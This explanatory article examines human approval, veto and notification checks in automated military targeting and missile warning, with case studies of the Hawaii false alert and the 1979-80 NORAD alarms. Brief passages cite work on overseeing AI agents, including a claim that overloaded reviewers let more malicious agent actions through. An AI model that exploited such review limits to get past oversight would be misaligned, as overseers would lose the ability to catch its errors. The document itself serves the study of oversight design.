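# Where human checks sit in automated military decisions

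## What is a human check, and where in a military decision sequence can it sit?

A human check is a point in a military decision at which a person examines what a machine has detected, labelled or recommended and can still change what happens next. Armed forces have automated parts of their decisions for decades. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a Cold War air-defence computer called Missile Minder that recommended which unit should deal with which threat. It could also generate the commands for an air battle itself if its operators allowed it to. Newer software searches images and intercepted signals for targets. A person usually stays somewhere in the sequence to catch mistakes.

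The machine can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning of an attack or threat that does not exist, and a missed threat is a real one that the machine reports too late or not at all. A reviewer who simply becomes stricter about warnings will reject more false alarms but also more true ones, so reducing both kinds of mistake takes better evidence. The reviewer can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough scrutiny. Later sections cover the experiments that measure this bias.

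### From detection to impact

Soldiers often use the term "kill chain", or "targeting sequence", for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US manual on choosing and striking targets, lists six steps for targets that turn up during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO (2016) uses nearly the same list but adds a step for exploiting the results. For targets known in advance, the US manual sets out a slower cycle in which staff build a file on each target before anyone schedules an attack.

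In a hypothetical example of the fast version, a drone's camera picks up a truck parked against a warehouse, and software flags the truck as a missile launcher.

When the sensor first reports something, a person can ask whether the sensor is working, whether anything is really there, and whether a second sensor detects it too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term "emerging target" for a detection worth evaluating, and leave the staff several options: keep looking, pass it to the slower planning process, discard it, or add it to the list of protected places. Nobody has committed to anything yet, so a mistake wastes little more than attention. But a check here covers only what the sensor reported, so no one can review a second truck that the camera missed.

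Classification comes next, in the fix step, which should produce a positive identification, a location accurate enough to aim at, and an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed. A person can compare the software's label with the raw picture, older pictures of the same yard, or reports from other sources, and can still correct a wrong label without harm. The exposure estimate deserves as much attention as the label because it sets the deadline for every later check. If the software predicts that the truck will leave in four minutes, the reviewer has four minutes to check, even if the prediction is wrong.

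A target's label can also go out of date. If the drone loses sight of the truck, the staff will probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. A planned target's label can be even older. In a reservation to the NATO doctrine, Italy stated that positive identification belongs to the execution phase only when forces strike targets of opportunity. On that reading, the people who carry out a planned strike may receive a target that has already been identified, possibly by analysts they never meet.

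The software then turns the label into a recommendation that specifies a weapon, an aim point and a time. Staff can check whether the weapon suits the target and what else is nearby. They may also ask what the software left out, since the recommendation does not show the options it discarded. Everything is still reversible at this stage because the strike is only a proposal.

Two reviews can follow. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether an object identified as a missile launcher really is one. Validation checks whether attacking a launcher at that location would be permissible and useful, given the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fire). Staff also consult the no-strike list, which covers schools, hospitals and other protected places. Validation depends heavily on the label being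 right. If a delivery truck has been mislabeled as a missile launcher, a lawyer can apply the rules correctly to the information in the file and still approve an attack on the truck.

Vetting is optional in the 2018 manual. The commander starts it, with support from intelligence agencies, for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have civilian as well as military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. They add that the agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to strike, so vetting can inform a decision but cannot stop it. The shortage of analysts is a fair reason to limit vetting, but the limit makes the check depend on someone recognising which targets are risky, and a target that everyone has confidently mislabelled will not look risky.

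Authorisation is the decision to attack. By this point the commander (or a delegate) usually works from other people's summaries of the identification and the restrictions, and from an estimate of the harm to civilians and civilian property that trained staff normally prepare. The commander can refuse, delay or ask for another look. During a delay the truck may drive away or, if it really is a launcher, fire, so the manual tells commanders to weigh the risk to civilians against the danger of not striking. For urgent targets it recommends making as many decisions as possible in advance and giving authority to the subordinate units with the best information. A commander can therefore authorise attacks on a type of target, under stated conditions, hours before one is detected, and a crew later decides whether what it has found fits.

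At release, the order reaches the crew or launcher that will fire. The people there may see the target live when the commander does not, and they can still hold fire if they notice that a family has walked out of the warehouse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say identification should continue throughout the engagement so that new information can affect the decision.

How useful a human check is after launch depends on the weapon. Nobody can call back a bullet or an unguided shell. Some guided weapons accept a command to divert or self-destruct in flight, which gives a last chance to stop the strike if somebody is watching, has a working link to the weapon and has the authority to send the command.

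Assessment begins after the weapon lands. The first look confirms the impact and estimates the damage. At this stage a person can prevent a second strike on the same place, correct the database, send help or open an investigation, but can't undo the harm to the people in the warehouse. The first look mostly doesn't show whether the target was the right one, because a strike on the wrong truck can also be a direct hit. A fuller assessment, including harm to civilians, comes later.

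In practice, several of these many places for a person to intervene can merge into one. When a single aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, its crew may find and identify a target almost simultaneously, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for a "much abbreviated" coordination and approval process. The checks otherwise made by the staff, by the commander and just before firing may then all fall to a two-person crew.

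### Approval, veto and notification

The form of a human check matters as much as its place in the sequence. Pre-action verification requires a person to check and approve a proposed action before it is carried out. A veto window gives a person a limited time to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. With post-action notification, the system acts and then notifies a person of what it did.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call the approval arrangement "management by consent" and the veto arrangement "management by exception". Their example is Patriot, the American ground-based missile-defence system, which offers both. An operator must approve a launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

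Approval and veto differ in practice when the operator does nothing, whether because they freeze, look at the wrong screen, lose a communications link, or stay unsure until time runs out. A system that needs approval then does not fire, while one that is only subject to a veto does. Which is safer depends on what the system is for. A strike on a warehouse can usually wait for approval, but a real incoming missile will arrive if nobody approves its interception in time.

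The loop terms describe the same arrangements from the person's side. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time, though people may still have designed it, set its limits and switched it on.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated air-power centre, reserve "on the loop" for a user who controls only the planning of what the machine will do. That definition excludes a user who can veto each shot. US policy has its own categories, which are covered with the current rules. The line between "on" and "out of" the loop also depends on how much time a supervisor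 has to intervene. A supervisor with a stop button but only one second to use it is effectively out of the loop, even if the system's design puts them on it.

### The ten-level scale

A ten-level scale that runs from full human control to full computer control offers a finer vocabulary. It originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people work with remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The version below follows the wording that Hawley and colleagues adapted from Sheridan's later work, and adds a column for what happens if the person stays silent.

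| Level | What the computer does | Does it act if the person stays silent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything | No |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | No |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | No |
| 4 | Suggests one | No |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Yes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Yes |
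| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Yes |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Yes |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person | Yes |

Levels 2 to 4 describe a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information and recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. At level 4 the person still has to carry out the action, which may force them to look at the details again, while at level 5 they only have to press a button.

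Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes from holding to acting. Patriot's semi-automatic mode falls below this line and its automatic mode above it. Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic against a ballistic missile as "trading control" to the computer. The switch is itself a human decision, but it covers every engagement until somebody switches back, so the operator makes one judgement where semi-automatic mode would have required many.

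At level 7, the system acts and then notifies a person. If the weapon takes a minute to arrive and accepts an abort command, a prompt notice still allows a late veto, so the person is on the loop. If the weapon arrives in two seconds, the notice serves only as a record. Level 8 is a weaker check because the system reports only when asked, and somebody must first suspect a problem. A system that has wrongly labelled one truck may label the next ten the same way before anyone queries it.

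The scale is limited because it gives a whole system one number. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and each stage can have its own level. A targeting system might collect and filter images at level 10 but wait for approval at level 5 before firing. Its operator would then decide whether to fire without controlling which information the system displayed.

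*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and calls the single scale "mind-limiting". It proposes separate axes for the amount of automation and the amount of human control, and recommends aiming high on both. This correction is reasonable, because software could automatically gather every available picture of the warehouse and flag contradictions between them, while still leaving a person an hour to decide and the power to refuse. The ten levels remain useful for the narrower purpose of specifying who must act, and by when, for the weapon to fire or not fire.

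### Why "in the loop" says too little

Two systems at level 5 both have a human in the loop, because each needs a person's approval for every strike, but they can differ widely in the time and information they give that person. The reviewer in one system might have an hour, pictures from a different sensor, the history of the site and a telephone line to an analyst, while the reviewer in the other has ten seconds, a score of 0.93 and two buttons.

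Some invented numbers show the difference between the two reviewers. Suppose each machine recommends 1,000 strikes and is wrong about 50 of them. The reviewer with separate evidence catches 40 of the 50 errors and mistakenly rejects 19 of the 950 sound recommendations. That leaves 941 approved strikes, of which 10 (about 1%) are wrong. The reviewer with only the score has almost no way to spot the errors, because the machine recommended all 1,000 strikes for their high scores. If this reviewer rejects 2% of them more or less at random, that removes one error and 19 sound recommendations. Of the 980 approved strikes, 49 (5%) are wrong, the same rate as before the review.

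An independent check here means one that draws on evidence other than the evidence behind the recommendation. The ten-second reviewer has no such evidence, and more time alone would not help much, because the reviewer would still have only the 0.93 to look at.

But the careful reviews take 1,000 hours of work, compared with under three for the quick ones. This difference is also why the United States decided not to vet every target, and why a force that wants more strikes per day will feel pressure to make the check less thorough while keeping the approval step.

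Showing operators more information is only a partial remedy. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed detailed capabilities and constraints. The other showed the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. In preliminary results, military users generally agreed that the detailed display overloaded them, but they felt that the graphical one did not show enough to understand the problem completely. Workload also matters. In a simulation, operators supervising missiles in flight performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

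A reviewer also needs to know how the machine reaches its answer and where it tends to go wrong. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8, and automation bias ranked second from bottom, at 3.0. These rankings are opinions about danger, not counts of errors, and the groups were too small for statistical comparison. Still, the technical specialists worried about automation bias more than the others did, and the researchers suspected that people who know the system better are more likely to see the potential for it. If so, the crews most exposed to the bias may rank it low.

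The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Long quiet periods make it harder to stay alert for the rare moment that needs a decision. This is one reason Cowen and Williams prefer approval to veto. They argue that having to consent keeps the operator engaged, but they offer this as a design argument and report no trial of it. They also make an exception for cases where there is almost no time to decide. Requiring consent does not guarantee attention, because an operator who has pressed "approve" 400 times this week without incident may have stopped reading the screen.

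## Which errors can a check before action catch that a notice afterwards cannot?

A check before action can stop an irreversible mistake, such as a strike on a mislabelled delivery truck. A notice afterwards can only help staff avoid repeating it.

How much protection a notice afterwards gives depends on what causes the errors and how fast they come. Suppose 20 wrong recommendations all come from one out-of-date record (the strike on the school in Minab, covered later, also involved one). Correcting the record after the first wrong strike could prevent the other 19. If the 20 errors have unrelated causes, such as a mistyped grid reference or glare on a lens, correcting one doesn't prevent the others. And if all 20 weapons launch within the same minute, nobody has time to learn from the first impact. A check before action can work in all of these cases because it doesn't depend on learning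 from an earlier wrong strike.

The notice also has to reveal the mistake, which a report of a direct hit doesn't do.

Many acts are easier to reverse than a strike. An officer can easily delete a wrong entry from a target list. A mistaken order to evacuate a base does more harm the longer it goes uncorrected, so a fast notice prevents some of it. Similarly, for AI agents, which are software that carries out chains of actions by itself, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checks to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for agents that take irreversible actions to get confirmation before high-impact steps, because later review isn't enough.

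### When approval is worth its cost

Approval causes losses of its own. Reviewers sometimes refuse sound recommendations, and every review takes time. Approval is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds those losses:

p·d·H > (1 − p)·r·M + C

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches a wrong one, and H is the harm from a wrong act. Their product is the average harm that a review prevents. The other terms count against the review: r is the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct recommendation, M is the loss from that rejection, and C is the loss from the delay, which applies to every recommendation.

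H should include only the harm that would remain after the best available correction. If staff can reverse a wrong act within a minute, H is the harm done in that minute, and a notice may be good enough. H, M and C also have to be in the same units, which is hard when H is a family's lives and M is a launcher that escaped. The inequality doesn't determine how to weigh those, but it separates that question from factual ones, such as how often reviewers catch errors.

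The US military requires more certainty for some missile warnings than for others. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. The instruction may since have been replaced. Under it, when missiles are aimed at forces within a region, a fast report matters more than an unambiguous one, even if this means more false reports. Warning of a strategic attack must be both timely and unambiguous. Troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose only a few minutes, so H is small, while the missiles' short flight time makes C large. A president who retaliates against an attack that never happened could start a nuclear war, so H is large enough to justify a careful check even when p is tiny.

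*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler model for AI agents. If errors don't affect one another, the best policy is to review every action when an unreviewed action's expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. This is the condition above with a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and r = 0). If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, the best policy changes because harm grows faster than the number of unreviewed actions. For a low-stakes agent whose expected harm per action was about a third of the cost of a review, the best policy was still to review about a fifth of its actions. Targeting errors could spread similarly if a truck wrongly labelled as hostile makes the next vehicle parked beside it look hostile too.

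None of the terms is fixed. The catch rate d probably falls as requests pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets hundreds of requests is more likely to let a malicious action through than one who gets five. Its results come from modelling, not tests on people, so they show how more approvals could make matters worse but not how often they do. C can also fall. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests holding only the actions that depend on the one under review. A force could similarly move an aircraft into range while an analyst checks the target.

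### A thousand recommended strikes

In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 strikes, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer with separate evidence catches 60% of the wrong ones but also refuses 5% of the 980 valid ones. A reviewer who relies on the same faulty database as the software catches only 5% of the wrong ones and also refuses 5% of the valid ones. A person with a veto judges cases as accurately as the reviewer with separate evidence but reaches only a quarter of them before the weapon is fired. Staff who receive notices after the strikes find a shared cause of the errors after five wrong strikes.

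| Arrangement | Wrong strikes prevented | Wrong strikes carried out | Valid strikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, separate evidence | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| Approval, same faulty database | 1 | 19 | 49 |
| Veto, a quarter examined in time | 3 | 17 | about 12 |
| Notice, strikes one by one | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Notice, strikes simultaneous | 0 | 20 | 0 |

When approval draws on separate evidence, it prevents 12 wrong strikes but also blocks 49 valid ones. Leaving the delay aside, it does more good than harm only if a wrong strike is more than about four times as bad as a refused valid one. That is easy to accept when the refused target is a parked truck that will still be there tomorrow, but much harder when it is a launcher about to fire on a town, because the harm from refusing a valid strike (M) may then be as large as the harm from a wrong one (H).

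The reviewer who uses the faulty database does no better than chance, so that review is worth having only if a wrong strike is 49 times as bad as a refused valid one. A force that wants a better check should therefore usually pay for other evidence before it pays for a second reader of the same file.

The veto breaks even at the same four-to-one ratio as approval with separate evidence, because the person judges the cases they reach equally well. It also avoids most of the waiting, but 15 of the 17 wrong strikes go ahead without anyone looking at them first.

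When the strikes come one by one, notification does better than approval because it results in five wrong strikes instead of eight and blocks no valid ones. That result generously assumes that all 20 errors share a cause, that staff recognise each wrong strike before the next one, and that they can fix the cause without halting valid strikes. Suppose instead that the force strikes 100 targets a day, two of them wrongly, and that investigators need three days after the fifth wrong strike to find the cause. Six more wrong strikes happen in the meantime, so the notices prevent nine wrong strikes instead of 15.

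Using approval and notification together works better than using either alone. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, they stop, on average, three of the first five wrong recommendations, and the other two become strikes. If those five errors are enough to expose the shared cause, the force makes only two wrong strikes. Errors caught before a strike reveal the faulty record just as well as errors found afterwards, as long as somebody keeps a list of refusals and looks for a pattern.

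More accurate software weakens the case for requiring approval for every strike. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong and the reviewers stayed the same, they would still refuse about 50 valid strikes, so approval would do more good than harm only if a wrong strike were more than about 83 times as bad as a refused valid one. This is the strongest argument for relaxing approval as a system builds a good record, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows for AI agents. But a good record shows only that errors were rare under past conditions. A database that was accurate in peacetime may go out of date within weeks once people flee and buildings change use.

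### Why a second opinion needs its own evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why a second source can be worth so much. Take an invented sensor that watches for missile attacks. On any given occasion the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is none. After one warning, the probability of an attack is

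(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

A million occasions would include 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, because there are so many quiet occasions. So only 99 of roughly 1,100 warnings would be real.

A second sensor that is just as accurate but fails for different reasons would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and only one of the 1,000 false alarms, so two warnings raise the probability of an attack to 99%. If the second sensor gives no warning, the probability falls to 0.1%. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) describes the same procedure for radar, in which the probability after one measurement becomes the starting point for the next.

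The second warning raises the probability to 99% only if the sensors are independent. Suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also triggers the second, perhaps in a computer that processes data from both. The second sensor would then confirm about 101 of the 1,000 false alarms, and two warnings would mean only a 49% chance of an attack. If the second screen repeats the first sensor's data, the probability stays at 9% however many people look at it. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, uses separate sensors for this reason, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) reports that satellites exposed the false alarm of 1979 by showing no launches.

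Combining sensor data can weaken this protection. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe Chinese research on merging measurements from several sensors into one verdict about whether a missile is coming. Merging reduces the effect of noise in any single sensor, but an operator who sees only the merged verdict may not be able to tell whether two kinds of sensor detected a missile or just one. Richter and Tom worked from published papers and acknowledge that they can't be confident about what China requires before a launch.

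A sensor's silence is strong evidence against an attack only if the sensor would very probably have detected one. If the second sensor detected just half of all attacks, its silence would leave the probability of an attack at about 5%. Silence can even be evidence of an attack. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) applied a Bayesian warning model to the approach to Pearl Harbor and concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time.

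The starting probability is usually the least reliable number in these calculations. There is no long record of nuclear attacks to estimate it from, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such estimates may rest on little evidence. If the starting chance were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, two independent warnings would raise the probability of an attack to only about 50%. Two warnings that justify near-certainty in a crisis, when an attack is more likely to begin with, could therefore leave serious doubt at a quieter time.

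In conventional war, people can at least count missile attacks and aircraft flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses figures from a Pentagon advisory board for the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the hypothetical sensor had examined each of these once, it would have detected the nine missiles and misidentified about 41 aircraft as missiles, so more than four in five of its warnings would have been false.

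### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii warned its residents of an incoming missile that didn't exist. The case tests both a check before action and a notice afterwards, because the software asked for confirmation before sending the alert and staff learned of the mistake almost immediately. However, it involved a public warning rather than a weapon, and the error began with people, not with a machine's recommendation. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the fullest timeline, presenting the early findings of investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

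The state's emergency agency was running a surprise drill during a shift change. At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretended to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill", a line from the script for a real alert. The day supervisor had misunderstood who was taking part and wasn't there to oversee the drill.

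Three warning officers heard the recording on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and so believed that the threat was real. He refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, who couldn't fully judge his account. He picked the live alert from a menu that listed tests and live alerts together. He then clicked "yes" on a prompt that read, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and at 8:07 the warning went out to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

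The prompt was an approval step that had almost no chance of catching this error, because the officer who had to confirm the alert was the only person in the room who had misunderstood. Its wording was the same for tests and live alerts, and it didn't let the officer reread the message. Better wording might have stopped someone who had picked the wrong template by accident, but it would hardly have stopped an officer who believed that a missile was on its way.

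No rule required the officer who sent the alert to check with a colleague or a supervisor. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, argued that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, since nobody else there thought the threat was real. That is convincing for this event, but the other officers had heard the same recording and understood it better. If the night supervisor had left out the word "exercise", they might all have believed it. A call back to Pacific Command would have caught that error too, because the command already knew there was no missile.

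A second check would have delayed the alert. Fortune (2018) reported that the head of the state agency estimated a real missile from North Korea would leave 12 to 13 minutes of warning. A 30-second sign-off would use up about 4% of that, and in a real attack the delay could lead to deaths. But the agency was running an unusual number of surprise drills, so a call announcing an attack was far more likely to be a drill than a real attack. With p that high and colleagues in the same room who knew the call was a drill, the cost condition favours the sign-off.

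Nobody who relayed the alert could have caught the mistake. McGinnis explained that phone companies and broadcasters have no discretion to question an alert. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the network that carries the alerts, but its staff can't tell whether one is a mistake, according to *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department.

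The notice afterwards came quickly. The sender's phone sounded the alert at 8:08, and by 8:10 the agency's director had told the governor and Pacific Command that there was no missile. The agency didn't cancel the alert until 8:12. A state investigation described in DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* found that the sender, when told to cancel, "just sat there and didn't respond", so a colleague had to take over. The cancellation stopped further transmission but couldn't recall the messages already on people's phones, and it didn't send an all-clear. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20 but didn't send one through the alert system until 8:45, 38 minutes after the false warning.

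Most of that delay came from a lack of preparation. Wiley told the commission that the agency had never planned for a false alert and had no standard procedure for correcting one. The staff spent several minutes phoning county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. The governor couldn't share the correction until 8:24 because he didn't know his Twitter password. DHS OIG found that the staff knew they could send a correction without FEMA's permission but wanted advice on which type of message to use. They left FEMA a message at 8:26 and got through at 8:30. Once everyone was on the line, they agreed on the message type in 45 seconds.

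A sign-off before the alert would have prevented all 38 minutes of fear, while a correction written in advance might have cut them to a few. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. The FCC had the benefit of hindsight, but the main remedies were simple. The Hawaii agency now requires two officers to validate every alert and test, and it keeps a correction template ready. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) lists the FCC's wider recommendations, which include a confirmation prompt with specific wording and separate systems for live alerts and tests.

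Later that year the FCC (2018) also adopted a rule requiring reports of false alerts. Such reports can help prevent later errors, since different agencies may buy similar software and make similar mistakes months apart, but only if somebody acts on them. FEMA learned from alerting agencies that they couldn't perform several critical functions, and in 2015 it recommended that software makers let users preview and cancel alerts. Only some makers updated their products, and DHS OIG found in 2018 that FEMA still didn't require those functions. When Monterey Park, a city in California, sent a live message instead of a test, its software had no way to cancel the message.

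Two years after the Hawaii alert, an officer in Ontario sent a false warning about a nuclear power station, thinking they had switched from the live system to the training one. CJME reported that the officer realised the mistake immediately and asked supervisors how to fix it, but they were unsure whether or how to send a correction.

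## What stopped the nuclear false alarms?

Unlike the Hawaii alert, which frightened the public for 38 minutes, a warning of nuclear attack goes to people who can fire weapons in reply and may have only minutes to decide. In 1979 and 1980, American computers several times showed Soviet missiles approaching when there were none. Officials wrote memoranda about those alarms within days, and the US government has since declassified many of these documents, which record what the duty officers saw, whom they asked and how long they took. The evidence on a Soviet alarm in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995 is much thinner and comes mostly from later interviews.

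### How the United States judged a warning

US Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a system that relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites should have detected a launch almost at once from the heat of the rocket motor. Ground radars tracked the missile itself, within minutes if a submarine had fired it and several minutes later if it was an intercontinental missile, which took about 30 minutes to arrive. Other sources of heat can trigger a false detection by a satellite, but they give a radar nothing to track.

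The data went to four command posts. NORAD in Colorado assessed whether North America was under attack, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska controlled the bombers. The third post was at the Pentagon, and the fourth was its backup in Maryland. The satellites and one group of radars sent their data directly to all four. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other three.

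When something looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts joined a conference call. NORAD then told the others how much it trusted its equipment and whether it believed an attack was under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports these two judgements separately.

An alarm on 3 October 1979 shows why the two need separating. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the 4 a.m. call about it. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, and that NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system. The radar was tracking a real object, which Hart and Goldwater identify as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The Pentagon's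 duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. But no second radar had confirmed the track, the predicted moment of impact was passing, and the officer decided against it.

Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference and count how often each met between January 1979 and June 1980.

| Conference | Who takes part | Times held |
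|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

The routine conferences covered harmless events and changes to the sensors. The other 147, about two a week, dealt with detections of possible threats to North America. Of the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference, two came from real objects (the rocket body and a Soviet training launch) and two from computer faults.

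SAC didn't wait for a conference before it protected its bombers. In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began. The conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in the Soviet Far East. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to President Carter that crews had to react to any warning, however doubtful, because bombers no longer stayed in the air around the clock and a missile could destroy them on the ground.

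### The exercise data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a large Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. The computers automatically passed the warning to the other command posts, so screens in several places agreed, but only because they were repeating the same data. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains the official account given to Carter, most of it in a memorandum by Harold Brown, the defence secretary.

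NORAD's staff couldn't tell at once that the attack was false, because the scenario imitated a real one. But officers at SAC and in the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds they noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected no submarine missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

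By then the alarm had already sent up ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. This account comes from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Accounts differ about the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and no nuclear force had raised its alert. Wright (2015) states in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had the military's own reports, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

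Another discrepancy is in a National Security Archive headline, which states that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway". This is probably an error, since it contradicts Brown's memorandum and everything that happened next. The headline may be missing a "no".

Nobody fully explained how the test data reached the live display. Early press reports blamed an employee who had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive says that software being tested inexplicably moved into the live system. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

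### The faulty chip of June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the screen at the Pentagon's backup centre showed 9,000. Nobody had time to react. NORAD began looking for the fault but had not found it when the next alarm came on 3 June.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the timings of that alarm. It began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, when SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count quickly jumped to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC also telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. SAC's screen cleared for a while, but six minutes after the first display it showed another 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. A little later it showed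 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

The cause was a faulty circuit in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's own display received its data by a different route, so it showed no missiles, and the staff could not see the false numbers they were sending out.

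Hart and Goldwater found from interviews that staff at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern expected of a real attack, and staff at different posts were seeing different attacks. Brown put the time at two to three minutes.

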